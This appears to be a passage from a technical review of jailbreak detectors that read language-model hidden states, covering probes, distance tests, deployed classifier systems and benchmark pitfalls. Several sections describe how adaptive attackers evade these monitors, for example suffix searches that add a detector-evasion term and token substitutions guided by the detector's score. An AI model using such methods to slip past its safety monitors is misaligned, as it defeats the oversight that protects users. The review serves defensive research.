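The hidden-state plots in *TERM*, released in November 2026, cover only the beginning of the answer, up to the first eight generation steps. Unlike TrajGuard, they use only the update that one layer, the 12th of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds to the hidden state. The researchers averaged this update over those steps and scaled each average to length 1, so the plots show its direction but not its size.

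The plots compare seven families of attack with four benign sets: harmless instructions, school mathematics problems, general requests and a mixture. They show the scatter and the overlap with benign inputs described earlier. The researchers warn that the plots are only qualitative, so a detector might still find a direction in the full space that separates the groups.

These plots do not settle the conflict between drift and camouflage. Eight steps is well short of the average of 18 tokens TrajGuard took to detect even the attack it caught fastest, so the early overlap could still be followed by drift. The plots label points by attack family, not by whether the attack worked. In the paper's main tests, 38 per cent of the attacks on the undefended model failed, so the plots probably mix refusals with harmful answers. The researchers also left out the chat template that normally surrounds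 a user's message, which may have changed how the model responded.

Because the attacks were so scattered, the researchers built a defence that does not rely on a fixed region. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the same measurement for the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt, the defence shrinks or reverses the layer's updates. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of attacks that failed from 38.1 to 97.0 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent.

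When the researchers removed the comparison with the prompt, those refusals rose to 77.8 per cent. An answer's own prompt may be a better reference point than an average over many texts, although this experiment tested attention, not position. The researchers stress that their signal only controls how strong the intervention is and does not label an answer as harmful.

### How a trained probe differs from a distance test

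A linear probe gives each hidden state h a score:

z = w · h + b

Developers learn a probe's weights w and constant b from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and the probe responds only to movement along w. A test of distance to a safe region needs only safe examples, and it flags anything too far from them in any direction.

This can make a probe better at finding camouflaged outputs. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, a deviation of six standard deviations on one coordinate was too small to notice in the total distance. A probe trained on similar jailbreaks could put most of its weight on that coordinate and detect the deviation easily. However, the probe would miss a new kind of attack that is unusual only in directions to which it gives no weight. A distance test might catch that attack if the deviation were large enough.

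TrajGuard falls between the two, because it uses labelled harmful prompts but calculates its regions from averages and spreads instead of training a classifier. If both regions had the same covariance matrix Σ, the difference between the squared distances would simplify to

d_B² − d_M² = 2(μ_M − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

where μ_B and μ_M are the benign and malicious centroids and x is the reduced hidden state. This is a linear probe with weights 2Σ⁻¹(μ_M − μ_B). In practice the covariances differ, which makes the boundary curved.

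A working probe shows that harmful and harmless texts differ along some direction in representation space, but not whether jailbreak outputs lie inside the safe region. The success of probes in deployed systems therefore supports neither side of the dispute over drift and camouflage.

### Anthropic's probe on answers

Anthropic first protected its Claude models with separate text classifiers for prompts and answers, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and used 23.7 per cent more compute.

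Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor. Attackers had evaded the first system by scattering a request through computer code, or by having the model use code words such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Such an answer can look harmless without the prompt. The new text classifier therefore takes the prompt and the answer together as input, and a linear probe monitors the model's hidden states at every token and in every layer.

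Training the probe presented a problem because each label covers a whole exchange, while the harm may begin late. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error by the averaged score z̄:

weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s))

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A position that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3, so a harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

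The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the system. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small text classifier and nearly as well as one three times that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers. Its scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, which may be why the probe and the larger classifier worked better together than either did alone.

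In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent. Out of a million requests, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The probe's rate is close to the 5 per cent false-positive rate in the main test of RTV, the prompt detector described earlier. Such a rate is acceptable in a first stage because a positive result only triggers another check.

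The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
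| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Probes need less computation than a separate classifier because they reuse hidden states that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

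The evidence that the probe improved security is weaker. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. At the two-stage text system's rate, that many attempts would find 1.7 weaknesses on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The probe system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Some of its refusals may have been correct, so its 0.05 per cent refusal rate is not strictly a false-positive rate.

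### Google DeepMind's probes on prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the model's answers to future work. Their results are still relevant to averaging, because some test prompts hid a harmful request in a very long stretch of code.

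The table gives error rates in per cent. The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, but one averages its scores over the whole prompt and the other takes the highest value of a running average. The probe the researchers selected weights the tokens within short windows and takes the highest window score. In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads and classifies the text.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
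|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 |

Averaging over the whole prompt missed nearly every long attack. Taking the highest running average found them but raised many more false alarms, since a long text gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. The selected probe avoided most errors of both kinds without training on long prompts. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

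Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, but unlike Anthropic they used two cut-offs. Their system relies on the probe alone when its score is below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8 per cent of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, though the published error rates come from test sets, not the deployed system.

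## Tests of geometric detection under attack and on new data

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who did not know about the detector and on test prompts that resembled the training data. When researchers changed either condition, the rates often fell sharply.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors by adding the detector's score to the attack's objective. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the designers of MTK, used the same strategy against four detectors for language models. Their search for a suffix minimised

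L = (1 − λ) · L_comply + λ · L_evade

where L_comply is the loss from the 2023 suffix attack, L_evade falls as the prompt looks more normal to the detector, and λ sets the balance. For HiddenDetect, L_evade is the similarity between the prompt's hidden states and the refusal direction. SaP, another detector, encloses a safe region with flat boundaries and flags any prompt outside it, so L_evade is zero everywhere inside. The attack on SaP is therefore a deliberate boundary intrusion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain its success by the freedom that a space of so many dimensions leaves inside the boundaries.

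The table gives results for Llama-2-7B as percentages, with each detector set to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, while the others use hidden states.

| Detector | Ordinary suffix attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught | Adaptive attacks that succeeded unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83 | 4 | 78 |
| SaP | 73 | 0 | 62 |
| GradSafe | 71 | 12 | 50 |
| HSF | 38 | 28 | 48 |
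| MTK | 95 | 76 | 17 |

The researchers calculated the last column by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed. This calculation assumes that the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. On Vicuna-7B, the first four detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks and MTK caught 85 per cent.

MTK is harder to attack because it uses the ranks of a prompt's neighbours, which do not change smoothly, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient for them. The researchers tried three approximations with nine values of λ each, and the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection never exceeded 19 per cent. One setting cut MTK's detection rate to 29 per cent, but only 21 per cent of those attacks made the model comply.

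This is the best result for a purely geometric detector under adaptive attack, but MTK's designers chose the attacks. A missing gradient makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't show that none exist. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 84 per cent of the time.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, October 2026) describes a detector that did much worse. The detector is a small classifier attached to Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters and no safety training. Its inputs are token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. On JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests, the detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against attack templates fixed in advance.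 Its training data included 100 JailbreakBench requests, so it was probably tested on requests it had been trained on. But it also caught 99.4 per cent of the requests in AdvBench.

Thapliyal then simulated attackers who replaced one token at a time, for ten steps, keeping changes that lowered the score. An attacker who could see only the score evaded the detector with 28 of 30 plain harmful requests, and one who could compute gradients evaded it with all 30. Thapliyal counted any score below the threshold as an evasion, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer, so some of the altered requests may no longer have asked for anything harmful. Neither attacker succeeded with requests inside a role-play template, which Thapliyal attributes to the template spreading the harmful signal over many tokens. Ten replacements also change a smaller share of a longer prompt, so an attack with more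 steps might do better.

The paper's main aim was a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the input cannot change the verdict. Its simplest classifier updates a state x as it reads each embedding u:

x(t) = A · x(t − 1) + B · u(t)

If an attacker can shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ, the uncertainty r in the state obeys

r(t) ≤ a · r(t − 1) + δ · b

where a and b are the largest sums of absolute values in any row of A and B. If a is below 1, the uncertainty never exceeds δb/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and δb = 0.01, for instance, that limit is 0.1. If a is 1.091, as in one of Thapliyal's models, the bound allows an early disturbance to grow about 260-fold over 64 tokens.

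In a small test on toxic comments, keeping *a* below 1 raised the share with a guaranteed verdict from 41 to 59 per cent. However, the guarantee applies only to this simple classifier, not to the jailbreak detector, and it covers only shifts in the embedding smaller than those a typical spelling mistake causes. Replacing a whole word moves the embedding much farther.

Detectors that read the answer have similar weaknesses. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests probes that read an answer's first five tokens. When an attacker tried 21 variants and kept the one with the lowest probe score, the probe on Mistral caught none of the attacks. The probe on Llama caught 65 per cent, and 30 per cent still succeeded.

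Another attack supplied a harmless opening longer than five tokens. On Mistral, the probe flagged none of these attacks, and 52.5 per cent succeeded. On Llama, the probe blocked all of them but also every harmless answer in the comparison, so it was responding to the style of the opening. A detector such as TrajGuard, which keeps checking the answer as it is generated, should be less vulnerable to this tactic.

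In December 2024, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reported that attackers can get past defences that rely on hidden states. Kramár and colleagues write that their improvements to Gemini's probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier has held up better, since no attacker got full answers to all eight test questions. These attackers worked by trial and error, without the gradients that attackers in the MTK study had. An earlier Anthropic system with two text classifiers and no probe also held up by this measure against participants in the company's bounty programme, which rewards people who find weaknesses. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

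Evasion can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32.3 per cent with the other.

### Benchmarks that vocabulary can solve

Thapliyal also tested a much simpler detector, a linear probe trained by logistic regression on the average of a prompt's token embeddings. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench. None of the model's layers has processed the text at this point, so a token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears. Averaging also discards word order, so "the guard robbed the thief" and "the thief robbed the guard" have the same average. The detector can therefore use only the prompt's vocabulary.

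The result shows only that harmful requests in these collections use different words from the harmless prompts, which could reflect topic or style. Thapliyal goes further and concludes that harmful intent is already linearly separable in the embeddings. A detector that reads Llama's hidden states could also get a near-perfect score on the same data from these word differences, without using anything Llama learned in safety training.

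Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects are harder to classify correctly. At its standard threshold, Thapliyal's main detector flagged 55.7 per cent of harmless questions about subjects such as security, chemistry and medicine. Raising the threshold reduced this to 1.0 per cent, and the detector still caught 99.0 per cent of attacks. However, a threshold chosen for one set of prompts may not work as well on others.

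Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98 per cent accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was between 84 and 100 per cent accurate, usually above 95.

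The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 41.7 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench and 29.0 per cent of those in HarmBench. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on a different collection, detected less than 1 per cent of either. Probes on larger models did not consistently do better.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless copies. The table shows the probes' accuracy on AdvBench in per cent, which for the harmless copies is the share correctly classified as harmless.

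| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless copies | Reworded harmless copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless copies but far fewer after rewording, so they relied heavily on phrasing. Individual words also mattered, as the probes flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

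Safety training does not seem to explain the probes' success on familiar data, since probes on versions of the models without safety training were also at least 99 per cent accurate on that data. Their accuracy on AdvBench fell to levels similar to those of the probes on the safety-trained models.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on each of four collections. The probes failed to extract this information from the hidden states, but that does not show it was absent. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, and the training did not favour harmfulness over any other difference between the two.

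More varied training data reduces the problem without solving it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, then repeatedly trained a linear probe on 17 of them and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. There were also large differences within the averaged results. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9 per cent of attacks hidden in the data that an AI agent reads, but with Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none.

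Many of these collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source from the hidden state 89.1 per cent of the time. Fomin tried seven ways to stop probes from using such shortcuts, and none closed the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source made the probe 1.75 percentage points less accurate, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. So the directions that identify a collection seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, because removing 14 specific ones barely changed the result.

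A detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 points less accurate than the linear probe on the held-out collections, so measuring distance did not make detection more reliable on new data.

At similar false-positive rates, the probe caught 59.5 per cent of jailbreaks from unfamiliar collections, compared with 28.9 per cent for Llama Guard, a text filter. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4 per cent compared with the probe's 64.7 per cent.

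*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) improved results on unfamiliar datasets by adding an instruction after the user's message for the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that it does not affect the real answer. Average AUROC rose by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high.

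Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called A and B, with no explanation, worked almost as well, so the gain did not depend on words about attacks. This partly answers the criticism from Wang, Wei and colleagues, but David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

### Harm without harmful words

An instruction to put a metal fork in a microwave contains no alarming words, but a household robot that follows it could start a fire. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such instructions physical jailbreaks, even when they are not worded to get past a refusal. They compared these with textual jailbreaks, whose wording is openly dangerous. Their 600 test tasks consisted of 300 safe tasks, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical jailbreaks.

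Subtracting the average hidden state of safe tasks from the average for each kind of jailbreak, textual and physical, gave two directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, a cut-off along the textual direction misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks, and one along the physical direction misclassified 159. A boundary that used both directions still misclassified 148, or about a quarter. A linear probe on the full hidden state was 86.2 per cent accurate, which is about 83 errors, so much of the useful information lies outside the plane formed by the two directions.

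Detectors fitted only to safe tasks and textual jailbreaks missed most physical jailbreaks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, a probe caught 19.8 to 32.6 per cent of the physical jailbreaks, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance to each group's centroid caught 9.6 to 19.3 per cent. Detectors fitted to familiar kinds of harm may therefore classify new kinds as safe.

Vocabulary explained part of the full probe's success here too, since a classifier using only word frequencies was 79.8 per cent accurate. The researchers therefore built 10,000 instructions in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place. Each object and each place appears in both safe and unsafe instructions, so neither alone shows whether an instruction is safe. On this set, the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing.

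The probe reached an AUROC of 0.905 when the same combinations could appear in training and testing. But it reached 0.735 even when the researchers assigned the labels without regard to physics, so it could partly memorise combinations. On combinations left out of training, its AUROC was 0.718 with the real labels and 0.398 with the arbitrary ones. The score of 0.398 is below 0.5 because of how the researchers balanced the data. The hidden states therefore contained some information about physical danger beyond vocabulary, but too little for a reliable detector. On a sample of 2,000 instructions, the probe flagged 34.9 per cent of the safe ones and missed 31.0 per cent of the unsafe ones.

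### Models that refuse but are easily changed

Accurate classification of a model's outputs does not show that the model itself is robust. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, demonstrated this by training three small models to refuse harmful requests normally but comply after a small change to their hidden states. At one middle layer, the change is

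h′ = h + 0.06 · ρ · d

where d is a direction of length 1 from the original model's average hidden state to that of a deliberately harmful version, and ρ is the typical length of a hidden state. The change is thus 6 per cent of that length. It raised the rate of harmful compliance by 92 percentage points in the Gemma model, 91 in Llama and 79.5 in Qwen.

A probe trained on the original models' answers separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both the original and altered models, with nearly the same confidence. Its scores did not show that the altered models' behaviour was easier to change. When the researchers searched for small changes to the hidden states that would produce harmful answers, they succeeded on 54 to 86 per cent of prompts in the altered models and 3 to 48 per cent in the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12 per cent.

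This is a problem for measures such as AQI, which rate whole models. It matters less for a detector that screens individual answers, because the probe could still detect a harmful answer once the model produced one. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so the altered models show only that it is possible. Their training moved the hidden states at the end of the prompt towards those of the harmful version, while the probe was applied to the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt might have detected the difference.

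### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 99.9 per cent of jailbreaks and flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts. These are the average rates that *Revisiting JBShield* reports for RTV. If p is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

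d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p)) = 0.0000999 / (0.0000999 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.002

About 0.2 per cent of the detector's alarms are actual jailbreaks. In a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, 95 per cent would be.

The table applies the calculation to a million prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, using rates reported earlier for RTV and MTK on different attacks.

| Detector | False-positive rate (per cent) | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real (per cent) |
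|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTV | 5 | 99.9 | 49,995 | 0.2 |
| RTV | 1 | 81.1 | 9,999 | 0.8 |
| MTK | 1 | 74 | 9,999 | 0.7 |
| MTK | 0.1 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real but misses more jailbreaks. A detector that still caught nearly every jailbreak would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent for half its alarms to be real. This share also depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, 17 per cent of the alarms in the first row would be real.

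If a second check, like the one in Anthropic's system, removed 99 per cent of the false alarms in the first row and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, about 590 alarms would remain, and 15 per cent of them would be real.

### What a fair test needs

Harmful and harmless test prompts should match in topic and format, so that a detector cannot separate them by vocabulary or phrasing. Researchers can check this by running a word-frequency classifier on the same prompts. If this classifier does almost as well as the detector, the test provides little evidence about the value of hidden states.

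Whole attack families should be excluded from training and from the choice of layer and threshold. Kramár and colleagues reserved known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks for the final test, but Wang, Wang and colleagues chose their probe's layer before leaving out any combinations, so their AUROC of 0.718 may be slightly too high.

The harmless prompts should include many that sound dangerous. SelfDefend, a detector that asks a second language model to judge the prompt, caught 99 per cent of suffix attacks in tests by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. It also flagged 55 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming content, compared with only 4 per cent of ordinary ones. Cybersecurity is a useful subject for such tests because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate defensive work, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

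Each attack also needs a label showing whether the model complied. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 attacks and answers the other 40. A detector that flags all 60 refused attacks and 10 of the answered ones has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but it stops only a quarter of the attacks that would have caused harm. *Revisiting JBShield* avoids this problem in its attack tests by counting an attack as successful only if the output is unsafe and the detector does not flag it.

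Finally, the test needs an attacker who knows how the detector works and optimises against it. In RTV's test, the attacker had the refusal direction, the centroids and covariances, and the threshold. For a detector such as MTK, which provides no usable gradient, the attacker should also try searches that need only the detector's score. One such search evaded Thapliyal's detector on 93.3 per cent of plain requests.
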